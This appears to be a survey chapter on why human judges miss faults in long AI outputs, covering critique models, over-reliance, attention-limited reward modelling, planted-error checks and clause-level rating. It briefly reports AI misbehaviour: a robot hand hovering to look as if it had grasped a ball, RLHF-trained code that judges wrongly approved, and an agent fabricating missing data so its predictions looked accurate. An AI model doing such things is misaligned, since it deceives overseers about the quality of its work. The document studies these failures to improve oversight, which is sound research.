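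### Critics that point out faults

If judges miss faults because they don't know where to look, an AI system could show them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried this at OpenAI with paragraph-length summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. They had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw, and record the flaw. Other judges then listed every fault they could find. These judges had no time limit and were asked to take enough care to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time.

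Judges missed the planted flaw 73% of the time when unaided and 55% of the time when they saw eight AI-written critiques. The critiques added little time.

Every one of these summaries contained a flaw, so the test can't measure how often judges would reject a sound one. The people who had planted the flaws did check whether the criticisms were fair, and they accepted 73% of those from unaided judges and 71% of those from aided judges. But aided judges wrote more criticisms, so they also made more invalid ones. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and at those acceptance rates invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. A developer who counted all criticisms would therefore overestimate the increase in valid ones.

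Two years later, a larger experiment at OpenAI used code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic from the GPT-4 family and compared it with paid reviewers who had a median of five years' experience with Python. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into AI-written programs and described each one. They checked each bug against an AI critic, aiming for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The reviewers could run the code and consult manuals, and they spent a median of about fifty minutes on each program. The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

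Fifty minutes is generous for programs that were typically quite short, so lack of time can't be the main problem. McAleese and colleagues mainly blame the small number of comments that reviewers made without AI help, followed by missing knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and the difficulty of some bugs. The critic was compared with ordinary contractors, and McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely beat it.

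The critic also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters far more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Reviewers who started from the critic's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than unaided reviewers and invented fewer bugs than the critic did alone. Their reviews were no more comprehensive than the critic's own, so people contributed mostly by removing false alarms.

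McAleese and colleagues also applied the critic to ChatGPT training data that an annotator had already rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second annotators rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave only 6% a similarly low rating. Comparing the two percentages doesn't measure how much critiques improve detection, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had already flagged. The results do show that one annotator's "flawless" rating is weak evidence that an answer has no serious problems.

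Critiques help because checking an alleged fault is easier than searching for one. For example, a reviewer told that line 40 mishandles an empty list can test that claim in a minute. But the code reviewers mostly kept or deleted the critic's comments and seldom added their own, so any fault the critic missed was likely to go unreported.

### Assistants that supply an answer

A critic can only allege faults, so judges who trust it too much report faults that aren't there. An assistant that argues for an answer can also persuade judges to accept a wrong one.

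In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions while talking to a chat assistant. They did better than the assistant alone or people without it, both on factual questions and on questions about long passages. The researchers thought that cross-examining the assistant might have helped.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed these data and found that participants were less likely to answer factual questions correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. People may have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if talking helped. Much of the participants' success could be explained by a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the assistant told them. This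 strategy can't easily explain the results on passages. But if it explains the factual results, the advantage should shrink as AI systems come to know nearly everything their judges know.

Recchia and colleagues therefore picked subjects that few people know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 participants each answered four questions, spending a median of about seven minutes on each. Every question had two possible answers, and the assistant's initial answer was right on three of the four. Participants scored 55% before talking to the assistant and 71% afterwards. Someone who always accepted its initial answer would have scored 75%.

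We can calculate misses and false alarms from these figures. The assistant started with the wrong answer 192 times, and participants ended up with the right one in only 72 of those cases, a miss rate of 62.5%. To reach 71% overall, they must also have rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers, or 18%. Human review therefore removed 72 errors and added about 100. Even the figure of 72 overstates how well the participants did, because in 20 of those cases the assistant itself switched to the right answer during the conversation.

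Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, a simple form of debate. They did better than the other participants when the assistant's initial answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

Seven minutes without outside sources may not be a fair test. The second study gave 106 freelancers about twenty minutes of web research per question and paid $17.50 for each of 48 questions. Some could also earn a $15 bonus for each right answer. Everyone first saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, compared with 73% for participants with suggestions and 74% for those without.

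The participants' confidence was more worrying than their accuracy. After doing the research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. For example, someone who expects an answer to be right might look up three of its claims, find that two are true and feel reassured, even though the answer may depend on the third.

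The evidence suggests bias but doesn't prove it. GPT-4 may have been wrong on the questions where easily found information is misleading, which would also mislead an unbiased researcher. Participants moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so their research helped somewhat. Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, these results could be due to luck.

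It is also unsurprising that combining two sources of about 75% accuracy produced roughly 75%. If one adviser is right 75% of the time and another 73%, and each tells you only "A" or "B", you can't beat 75% by combining them, because your best choice when they disagree is always the slightly better adviser. To do better, you have to know which to trust on a particular question.

Judges may be biased even if nobody shows them an AI answer, because if they know a system is usually right and can guess what it would say, they may start from that guess. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone assessing whether a powerful AI system is telling the truth about its own aims. That person has probably spent months watching it be right about other things.

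### Showing evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that judges given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having judges. This is usually called over-reliance. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which parts of an assistant's output cause it.

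The judges were crowdworkers who checked single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The test set had 1,918 sentences, which more careful raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. Working alone with web access, the crowdworkers labelled 75.1% correctly, at about 25 sentences an hour. A majority vote among several of them was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

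The fact-checker produced up to 50 verdicts on each sentence, and its confidence was the share that matched the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those 280 sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The confidence score offers a way to know when to trust which adviser, which Recchia and colleagues' participants lacked.

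Jain and colleagues then tested nine versions of AI help and an unaided comparison on the hard sentences, with a separate group of about 72 people for each. Some judges saw the assistant's verdict, reasoning or confidence, while others saw only its search results, with or without quotations from them. The researchers split the results by whether the assistant's verdict was right.

When it was right, unaided judges were correct on 71.3% of sentences. Those who saw reasoning and verdicts together reached 86%. But when the assistant was wrong, the same display made judges significantly less accurate than if they had worked alone. Help therefore changes accuracy by

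$$a\,g - (1-a)\,l$$

where $a$ is the share of cases in which the assistant is right, $g$ is the gain in those cases and $l$ is the loss in the others. Here $a$ is 0.605 and $g$ is 14.7 percentage points, so a loss of 22.5 points when the assistant is wrong would cancel the whole benefit. Overall, this kind of help produced no significant improvement. If the assistant were right 95% of the time and the gains and losses stayed the same, accuracy would rise by almost 13 points. So a test on mostly easy material can make an assistant look excellent even if it does nothing for the cases that people actually need to review.

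Search results with quotations were the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. Judges who saw them scored 79.3% when the assistant was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. Unaided judges scored 61.5% on the cases the assistant got wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. The likely reason search results helped more is that an assistant can find the right page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Judges who don't see the conclusion have to read the evidence, whereas a verdict gives them a complete answer without any work, like the formula that participants in the Bonn experiment followed while ignoring the other one.

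With these quotations and majority votes on the hard sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which leaves about 167 wrong labels. Going by the published percentages, about 125 of these are on sentences that the AI labelled confidently and no person reviewed, so better help for judges can't fix them. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new sentences would probably be a little lower.

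The benefit of help didn't last. In a later round, the more practised crowdworkers labelled 82.7% of all sentences correctly without help. On the hard sentences, showing quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, and showing the assistant's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered it. A project that tests its assistant on new judges and then keeps using it for months could make experienced judges less accurate.

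### Length on its own

None of these experiments measures how size alone affects a judge, because none varies the length of the output while keeping its difficulty fixed. Their miss rates show that comparing across the experiments doesn't help either. The figures from Wen and colleagues are for outputs before RLHF.

| What people judged | Time | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-paragraph summary with a planted flaw (Saunders and colleagues) | No limit | 73% | No sound summaries in the test |
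| Argued answer about a 5,000-token passage (Wen and colleagues) | 3 minutes | 41–47% | Roughly 40% (estimate) |
| Python program (Wen and colleagues) | 10 minutes | 30% | At least 31% (estimate) |
| Chat assistant's answer in an unfamiliar field (Recchia and colleagues) | About 7 minutes | 62.5% | 18% |

Judges missed the most in the summaries, even though these were only a paragraph long and the judges had no time limit, because someone had deliberately hidden the flaws. How well a flaw is hidden can apparently matter more than the length of the text.

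In the studies where length varied, other things varied too. The hesitant texts that Hosking and colleagues studied were shorter as well as less assertive. Jain and colleagues found that giving judges arguments for both verdicts did not improve accuracy, and suspected that judges ignored the arguments because they contained twice as much text as the next longest kind of help. But the arguments also differed from the other kinds of help in content. Saunders and colleagues chose longer passages hoping to see a larger benefit from critiques, so they assumed that length matters but did not measure how much.

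To test the effect of length alone, researchers could take a short text with one planted error and add correct sections that are equally hard to read. One group of judges would get the same total time for the long version as others get for the short one, and a second group would get the same time per word. If only the first group missed the error more often than judges of the short version, the problem would be too little reading time, and a developer could solve it by paying for more hours or splitting the text among several people. If the second group also missed it more often, long texts would be harder to judge even at the same pace, and more hours alone would not be enough.

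Checking sentence by sentence would avoid part of the problem, but the agent's report has about a thousand sentences, and at the crowdworkers' pace of 25 an hour, checking it once would take 40 hours. If those sentences were about as hard to judge as Gemini's, a single judge would still mislabel about a quarter of them. Checking each sentence separately also leaves out comparisons between sections, such as section 6 with section 31.

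## How to tell from the judgements that reviewers were overloaded

The researchers in these experiments could count misses because they knew which outputs were faulty. A developer collecting judgements of new reports usually doesn't know which ones are faulty, and has to work out from the judgements whether the reviewers were overloaded.

### Hard because close, or hard because hidden

Suppose 100 judges compare report A with report B, and 55 pick A. The reports may be almost equally good, or A may be much better in a way that few judges noticed, such as a calculation in section 23 that is correct in A and wrong in B. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) calls a comparison "hard because close" when the outputs are nearly equal, and "hard because hidden" when they differ a lot but the difference takes effort to find. Bradley–Terry training treats both as a small difference in quality.

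Xing's model separates them:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

$p$ is the probability that a judge picks A. The left side, the log-odds, is zero when judges split 50:50. $\Delta$ is the true difference, or how much better A would look to a judge who had taken in everything relevant. $\beta$ is attention, which in this model also covers effort and skill, and $\eta$ is the default. With no default and attention fixed at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

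If the true difference is 2, judges pick A 88% of the time at full attention (1) and 55% of the time at an attention of 0.1. They would also pick A 55% of the time at full attention if the true difference were 0.2.

A default can lead most judges to pick the worse report when their attention is low. Suppose judges lean towards longer reports, and B is longer, so that $\eta$ is −0.5. At full attention the log-odds are 1.5, and 82% of judges still pick A. At an attention of 0.1 the log-odds are −0.3, and only 43% pick A.

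Xing's paper is a single-author preprint. Its main equation is what economists call a reduced form. Xing motivates the equation with a theory in which getting information takes effort, but assumes it rather than deriving it from that theory. The results below follow from the equation, and nobody has yet shown how well it describes people judging long reports.

### When no single score fits the choices

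Xing shows how to test whether any set of scores, one for each output, could have produced the judges' choices. If such scores exist, the log-odds of A over B equal $r_A - r_B$, and the log-odds of B over C equal $r_B - r_C$. Going round a loop from A to B to C and back to A, everything cancels:

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0$$

where $\ell_{AB}$ stands for the log-odds of A over B. Xing proves that suitable scores exist if every loop in the data sums to zero, and only then.

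In Xing's example, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose judges pick A over B 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.4), B over C 88% of the time (log-odds of 2), and A over C only 60% of the time. No single set of scores fits all three rates, because the first two imply that judges would pick A over C 92% of the time (log-odds of 2.4). This could happen if B and C share a layout, which makes C's missing analysis easy to notice beside B, while A has a different structure that makes it harder to compare with either.

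The majority is right about every pair, but the fitted ranking is wrong. Bradley–Terry training finds the scores that best fit all three percentages, which are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because it beat C so heavily. A developer who trained on these scores would push the model towards B, although 60% of judges preferred A to B.

This reversal comes from unequal attention. If judges gave every pair equally little attention, all the log-odds would shrink in proportion, and the scores would still rank the reports correctly. Judgements that favour long reports would also pass the cycle test, because the preference adds a fixed bonus to each long report's score. So a developer whose data pass the test can't conclude that the judges responded to quality.

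The test also takes a lot of reviewers' time when outputs are long. With 100 judgements of each pair, the sum round one loop of three reports has a standard error of about 0.35, which is small enough to detect a sum of 2 but not a sum of 0.4. At half an hour per judgement, those 300 judgements take 150 hours.

### Why more of the same labels may not help

Neither a larger reward model nor a larger dataset can recover the true difference from the choices alone. If reviewers choose report A 55% of the time, A could be better by 0.2 and judged at full attention, better by 2 and judged at an attention of 0.1, or worse by 2 and judged at an attention of 0.1 with a default of 0.4 favouring A. Collecting more choices would measure the 55% more precisely but wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, since all three predict it. Xing proves that for any set of true values, some combination of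 defaults reproduces the data exactly.

Ruling out defaults helps a lot. The majority then favours the better output in every pair where attention is above zero, and only the size of the difference remains unknown. So a developer who wants no more than a ranking should worry most about defaults, and about getting enough labels to see the majority. Xing gives a lower bound on that number when there is no default and attention is known:

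$$n \geq \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\Delta^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong output. Because the formula squares attention, a tenth of the attention costs a hundred times the labels. For a true difference of 2, a majority vote of three judges at full attention finds the better report 96% of the time. At an attention of 0.1, a majority vote needs about 270 judges to reach 95%. (The ratio is 90 instead of 100 because the square rule is exact only for small differences.)

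This also affects which pairs a developer should send to judges. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative when the outcome is most uncertain, which favours collecting extra labels on pairs that split judges evenly. In Xing's model, a label from a judge with zero attention and no default is also completely unpredictable, but it contains no information about quality. A developer who keeps collecting labels on the most uncertain pairs may therefore be paying for random labels.

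### Chatbot votes and rotated bars

Xing ran the cycle test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. Voting noise alone would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and it left 4.2% or more in fewer than 1% of simulated datasets.

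A single score per chatbot doesn't quite fit the votes, but the misfit is small and is weak evidence about how carefully voters read. The votes pool many people and prompts. If one chatbot is good at code and another at poetry, and different pairs happened to get different prompts, loops could fail to cancel even if every voter read every word. The result also weakened (p = 0.06) when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

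The other case study used data from a simpler task, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. The same difference affected some people's choices six times as much as others'. Gaze behaved somewhat like a default. Looking at one bar for an extra second went with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as large as the increase from a full step of real difference. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it.

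Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice showed which bar was probably better but almost nothing about how much better, while the response time gave some information about that. Xing concludes that response times could help to tell a near-tie from a large difference that judges failed to see. The experiment doesn't test this, because a large difference between two bars is easy to see. When a large difference is hard to see, a judge might answer slowly, as with a near-tie, or might give up and answer quickly.

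### Planted errors

A developer can't tell from a judge's choices alone whether the judge didn't care about a flaw or didn't notice it. One way to find out is to plant errors in the report being judged. If the judge finds six of ten planted errors and nine genuine ones, the report probably contains about 9/0.6, or 15, genuine errors, so the judge probably missed about six. Planting errors in both early and late sections also shows whether the judge got to the end, and planting a contradiction between two distant sections tests whether the judge connects them.

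The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as genuine ones, but they are often easier. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers inserted 100 errors into psychology papers, and AI reviewers found them so easily that the test was useless. The researchers had to delete information to make harder errors, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on an AI system that answers questions by querying a database. Checks by an AI judge blocked 70–90% of answers with planted errors, but the full scoring system blocked only 43.7% of the AI system's own wrong answers. It also blocked over a third of the unaltered correct answers, so some answers with planted errors were blocked for reasons unrelated to the error.

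Both studies tested software, and the gap for human judges may be larger or smaller. If it were similar, and the judge in the example found genuine errors only half as often as planted ones, the report would contain 30 genuine errors instead of 15. The number of planted errors a judge misses is therefore more like a minimum than an estimate of how much the judge misses. Planted errors also don't measure false alarms, so the developer also has to give the judge some sections that an expert has already found sound. The developer has to keep verdicts on altered reports out of the training data for the originals.

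Attention checks are similar to planted errors but easier to make, and usually consist of an instruction hidden in the material, such as "select option 2 here". In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed a check designed to be simple and visible. Failing such a check is strong evidence that a judge isn't reading, but a judge who passes may still be unable to do the task. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers hired people to label TikTok comments about immigrants, and one candidate passed the attention checks but barely agreed with the others about which comments were negative (an average kappa of 0.13).

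Asking reviewers a question about the content may work better. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals had half an hour to use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left. This was in the instructions, but eight of the 20 couldn't say afterwards whether the data contained that information. In most of the models, the agent had invented the missing records from the same variables it then used to predict them, so the high accuracy was meaningless. Unlike reviewers, these people also directed the work, but a reviewer who can't answer such a question about a report probably hasn't understood it well enough to rate it.

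### Repeats, swaps, clocks and confidence

Showing a judge the same pair of reports twice, some weeks apart, tests whether the first answer was more than a guess. A judge who picks the better report 88% of the time, independently on each occasion, gives the same answer twice in 79% of cases. For a judge who picks it 55% of the time, the figure is 50.5%, almost the same as the 50% expected from coin tossing. However, answers can also differ because the reports are close in quality, or match because the judge remembers the first answer or always picks the longer report.

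Swapping the order of the two reports measures a different default, which is to favour whichever report comes first. Suppose judges pick A 69% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.8 and −0.4. Their average, 0.2, is the effect of A's content, and half the gap between them, 0.6, is the advantage of coming first. In this example, position has three times the effect of content. A developer can cancel the position effect by showing each order equally often, but this doesn't remove a preference for length, because the longer report is the same one in both orders. Measuring that preference would require comparing a report with a padded version of itself.

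Response times are most useful for ruling out that a judge read the whole output. A judge who returns a verdict on a 20,000-word report after four minutes can have read only about 1,000 words of it. A long response time is much weaker evidence that they read it all, since they may have left the page open while doing something else. Even real effort doesn't guarantee accuracy. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, judges took slightly longer to evaluate programs from the model after RLHF, but approved far more wrong ones. Recording the time spent on each section would at least show which sections nobody opened.

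Stated confidence was only modestly related to accuracy in the lottery and probability experiments, and it may partly reflect how much people trust AI. In the employee study, people who had trusted AI more beforehand were much more confident in their finished work (a correlation of 0.68). Ma and colleagues found no significant link between that trust and the quality of the work, though with only 20 participants they could have missed a modest one. Still, a developer who gives more weight to confident judges may end up favouring those who already trust AI.

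### Judging a sample again with far more time

The most direct way to tell whether reports are close in quality or differ in ways reviewers missed is to increase the reviewers' attention and see whether their answers change. A developer could take 30 pairs of reports on which half-hour judgements split roughly evenly, and have two people independently spend five hours judging each pair. If the reports are close, the two people should still agree on about 15 pairs. If the reports differ by 2 and the extra time raises attention from 0.1 to 1, the two people should agree on about 24.

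Judges might also agree more often because they share the same defaults, so they should write down the difference that decided their judgement for someone else to check. If a judge changes their mind because of a wrong calculation in section 23, and the calculation really is wrong, then the judge had missed a real difference the first time.

This check takes 300 hours, as long as 600 of the original judgements. It also misses faults that the judges can't find in five hours, such as a false claim in a field neither of them knows. If the judges still disagree about a pair after five hours, the two outputs may be close in quality, or the pair may need different judges.

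### Many cheap labels or a few expensive ones

Under Xing's square rule, a label that costs ten times as much is worth buying if it multiplies attention by more than the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Raising attention from 0.1 to 1 easily meets this threshold. But nobody has measured how attention grows with time spent on a long report, and the growth presumably slows once the judge has read everything and checked the main claims.

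Cheap labels look even worse when judges fall back on a default. In the earlier example, where judges lean towards the longer report, 43% pick the better one. The majority of ten thousand such labels would almost certainly favour the worse report.

Spending longer on each judgement means covering fewer cases. In 100 hours, judges can compare 200 pairs of reports for half an hour each, or 20 pairs for five hours each. If one report in 100 contains a certain type of error, the error has a 98% chance of appearing in the 200 pairs and only a 33% chance of appearing in the 20. But a judge who gives each pair very little attention would probably overlook it anyway. If quick judgements are close to random, I expect it is better to judge fewer pairs and spend more hours on each. Covering more pairs is likely to help more when judges already pick the better output most of the time.

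Higher pay doesn't guarantee more attention. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels suggested by an AI system, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference to their work. *Real-World Summarization* reports spending almost £800 on crowdworkers, with screening, several pilots and a bonus for passing the attention check, and still getting poor judgements. It concludes that crowdworkers are unsuitable for subjective tasks with long inputs. The extra money has to pay for something that raises attention, such as reading time, relevant expertise or tools for checking claims.

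A developer can also combine the two by collecting many cheap labels and a small random sample of expensive ones. The expensive labels then show how often the cheap ones are wrong and on which kinds of report.

### Correcting for what the judge believed

A developer could try to interpret the labels better instead of improving them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera, and people who thought it had grasped the ball approved of what it did. If the developer knows what these people believed, their approval is still useful, because it shows that they value grasping.

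Lang and Forré describe each output by a list of features and assume its value is a weighted sum of them. The judge's score uses the same weights but applies them to the features the judge believes are present. In one of their examples, the features of a program include whether it is valid and whether it has a security vulnerability. Suppose a judge gives 5 points to a valid program without noticing its vulnerability, and −5 to another valid program whose vulnerability they notice. Being valid is then worth 5 and a vulnerability −10, so the developer can correct the first program's score to its true value of 5 − 10 = −5 without asking the judge again.

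If the judge never noticed a vulnerability in any program, their scores would contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are. A reward function that favoured vulnerabilities would fit the scores as well as one that penalised them. The correction therefore works only if judges notice each important type of fault at least sometimes.

It also needs a lot of outside knowledge. In the basic version, the developer must know all the relevant features, which of them each output has, which ones the judge believes it has, and the judge's exact scores. A developer who knows all this has already found the vulnerability and can only learn how much the judge minds it. That is useful when people's values are in doubt, but it doesn't help find a wrong calculation in section 23.

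Lang and Forré relax these requirements by showing that a broader model can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can and the feedback still determines a single answer. They suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a very capable AI model. To imitate the judge's blind spots, a developer might prompt that model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and weaker version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments. An overloaded judge would be especially hard to imitate, because what the judge misses depends on which 14 of the 40 sections they read.

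A simpler correction adjusts for how reliable a judge is likely to be on each comparison. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adds this adjustment to the Bradley–Terry model and reports that the resulting reward models give more weight to factual accuracy than those from existing methods. In Xing's terms, the developer divides the log-odds by an estimate of attention. If planted errors suggest that attention was 0.1, a log-odds of 0.2 becomes a corrected difference of 2. But the division also magnifies the noise. With 100 judgements, the log-odds have a standard error of about 0.2, so the corrected difference has a standard error of about 2, and the developer still can't be confident that A is better.

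## Choosing the unit: the whole output, a part or a single criterion

If a judge can't give a whole report enough attention, the developer can ask about a smaller part of it or about one quality at a time. Several research teams have had judges assess the same outputs both ways. They mostly measured agreement, so we learn much more about which questions get consistent answers than about which get correct ones.

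### Clauses instead of whole summaries

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) studied summaries of about 200 words, a hundredth of the length of the agent's report. Even that length deterred researchers from evaluating summaries by hand. In 73% of the 162 papers that *LONGEVAL* surveyed, nobody had evaluated long summaries by hand.

The experiment used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Some judges scored each summary as a whole for faithfulness, meaning that the source document supports everything in it. Others marked each clause as faithful or unfaithful, and the summary's score was the percentage of faithful clauses. Three judges evaluated each summary under each method.

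For the stories, the three judges' scores had an average standard deviation of 18.5 points out of 100 when they judged whole summaries and 6.8 when they judged clauses. The drop was smaller for biomedical articles, from 11.8 to 7.3. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

Part of this improvement is arithmetic, because an average of many answers varies less than a single answer, even when the answers are random. If judges tossed a coin for each of a summary's 24 clauses, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 10 points (50/√24), already far below 18.5. A smaller spread helps when comparing systems, but it doesn't prove that the judges read more carefully.

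A test with known answers provides better evidence. Krishna and colleagues changed names or added negations in 50 clauses, mixed these with 50 unaltered ones, and found that judges classified 93% of the clauses correctly. They didn't give the same test to people judging whole summaries, so we don't know whether judging clause by clause was more accurate than judging the whole summary or only more consistent.

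Judges took a median of 41 seconds per clause. The first five clauses of a summary took nearly two minutes each, and almost all of the judges asked said they had to read the entire source first. Highlighting the source sentences most relevant to a clause sped up those first few clauses but made little difference overall. If the agent's report had as many clauses per word as this 24-clause summary, it would have about 2,100 clauses, and checking them at 41 seconds each would take about 24 hours.

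### Clinical answers, sentence by sentence

Faithfulness is only one quality. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, compared units on three. Six physicians judged 300 short answers to patients' questions, written by doctors or by one of two language models. In one condition they rated the whole answer. In the other, the interface highlighted up to six of its sentences in turn, and they rated each sentence in the context of the full answer. Agreement between physicians, measured by a version of kappa, depended heavily on the quality they were rating:

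| Criterion | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Telling the patient about risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

The two figures for sentences come from processing the same ratings in two ways. In one, an answer counts as incorrect if any sentence in it is incorrect, and as relevant if any sentence is relevant.

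Rating an answer as a whole took the physicians 239 seconds on average, and rating it sentence by sentence took 460. At the study's rate of $25 an hour, that costs $1.66 and $3.19 per answer. The physicians found rating by sentence more demanding but less frustrating, and they were no more confident in their ratings.

Agreement was clearly higher for sentences on correctness and for whole answers on relevance, but the figures partly reflect how lopsided the ratings were. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible ratings, however often judges use each one. In the sentence version, the average correctness rating was about 0.97 out of 1. Two doctors who each marked a random 97% of answers correct without reading them would agree 94% of the time, which gives a Randolph's kappa of 0.88 with two possible ratings and 0.91 with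 three. The real physicians surely read the answers, but their scores were almost the same, so the statistic can't be used to distinguish their agreement from that of doctors who didn't.

The relevance result has the same weakness. Average relevance ratings were about 0.85 for whole answers and 0.72 for sentences. If we treat these as the share of favourable answers to a yes-or-no question, doctors answering at random in those proportions would have a kappa of 0.49 for whole answers and 0.19 for sentences, only because the averages differ.

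Other versions of kappa adjust for how often judges use each answer, but lopsided ratings make these hard to interpret too. In *MARCH* (2025), a set of test questions for AI systems, five annotators agreed 98.9% of the time on one measure of quality, yet kappa was −0.006. Nearly all the answers were the same, so chance alone would have produced about as much agreement. Anyone comparing two units should report how often judges gave each answer, and include some faulty pieces so that "fine" isn't always the right answer.

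The choice of unit also changed which system looked best. Doctors' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when physicians judged each answer as a whole and 0.99 when they judged it sentence by sentence, while GPT-4's scored 0.92 and 0.98. The doctors wrote shorter answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that judges confused length with quality. They may be right, but a short answer can also contain only true sentences and still leave out something the patient needed to know. The lower score for the whole answer would then be fair. The study has no independent assessment of the answers that could settle this.

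### Letting judges mark the passages

Judges can also choose which parts of an output to assess. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators compared pairs of long answers that a small language model had written from a source document. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then picked the better answer. On average, they marked about five disliked passages per answer and one liked passage for every two answers.

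All four annotators judged the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa of 0.47), but negligibly on the exact passages and reasons.

CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this mismatch doesn't mean the annotators disputed each other's marks. Annotators didn't have to mark everything good or bad, so they could easily omit a mark they would have called reasonable if asked. If an answer has ten faults that everyone would accept, and each annotator marks five of them at random, two annotators will share only 2.5 marks on average. Boundaries add to the mismatch, since the marked passages averaged about 80 words and two annotators can object to the same claim but start highlighting at different sentences.

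The explanation is plausible, but CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test it by showing annotators each other's marks. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes a suitable method from translation research, in which annotators revise both their own marks and other people's, and researchers compare the revisions. If annotators mostly kept other people's marks and added new ones, the original differences were omissions. If they deleted many of those marks, the annotators really disagreed.

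Agreement on marked passages can be much higher when the task is narrower. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024), annotators marked translation errors in two rounds, using a standard set of categories. Their agreement on passages, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa), ranged from 0.44 to 0.88 across four translation directions.

Marking passages adds little time if the judge has to read both answers anyway. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, annotators took 455 seconds per pair with marking and 419 seconds without, a difference of 9%, and the marks were useful for training despite the low agreement. But a developer shouldn't treat unmarked passages as approved. The judge may have thought a passage was fine, missed its fault, or decided they had marked enough.

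It also helps to ask for an overall score after annotators have marked the errors. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators marked translation errors as major or minor and then scored the translation. This was 32% faster than an older method in which they also classified each error, and agreement was higher. The annotators' own scores were better than scores calculated from their marks alone.

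### Why some qualities need the whole

A judge can check whether a clause is faithful by comparing it with the source, ignoring most of the other clauses. To decide whether the clause is relevant, the judge has to consider the rest of the answer. If a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together, a sentence about how one of them works may be useful background or just padding. Two physicians might disagree about whether that sentence is relevant, even though both think the answer as a whole addresses the question.

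Omissions are even harder to judge, because there is no sentence to highlight. To notice a missing warning, a physician has to work out what the answer should have contained. This difficulty probably explains why agreement about risks was low with both units. Bologna and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist of risks.

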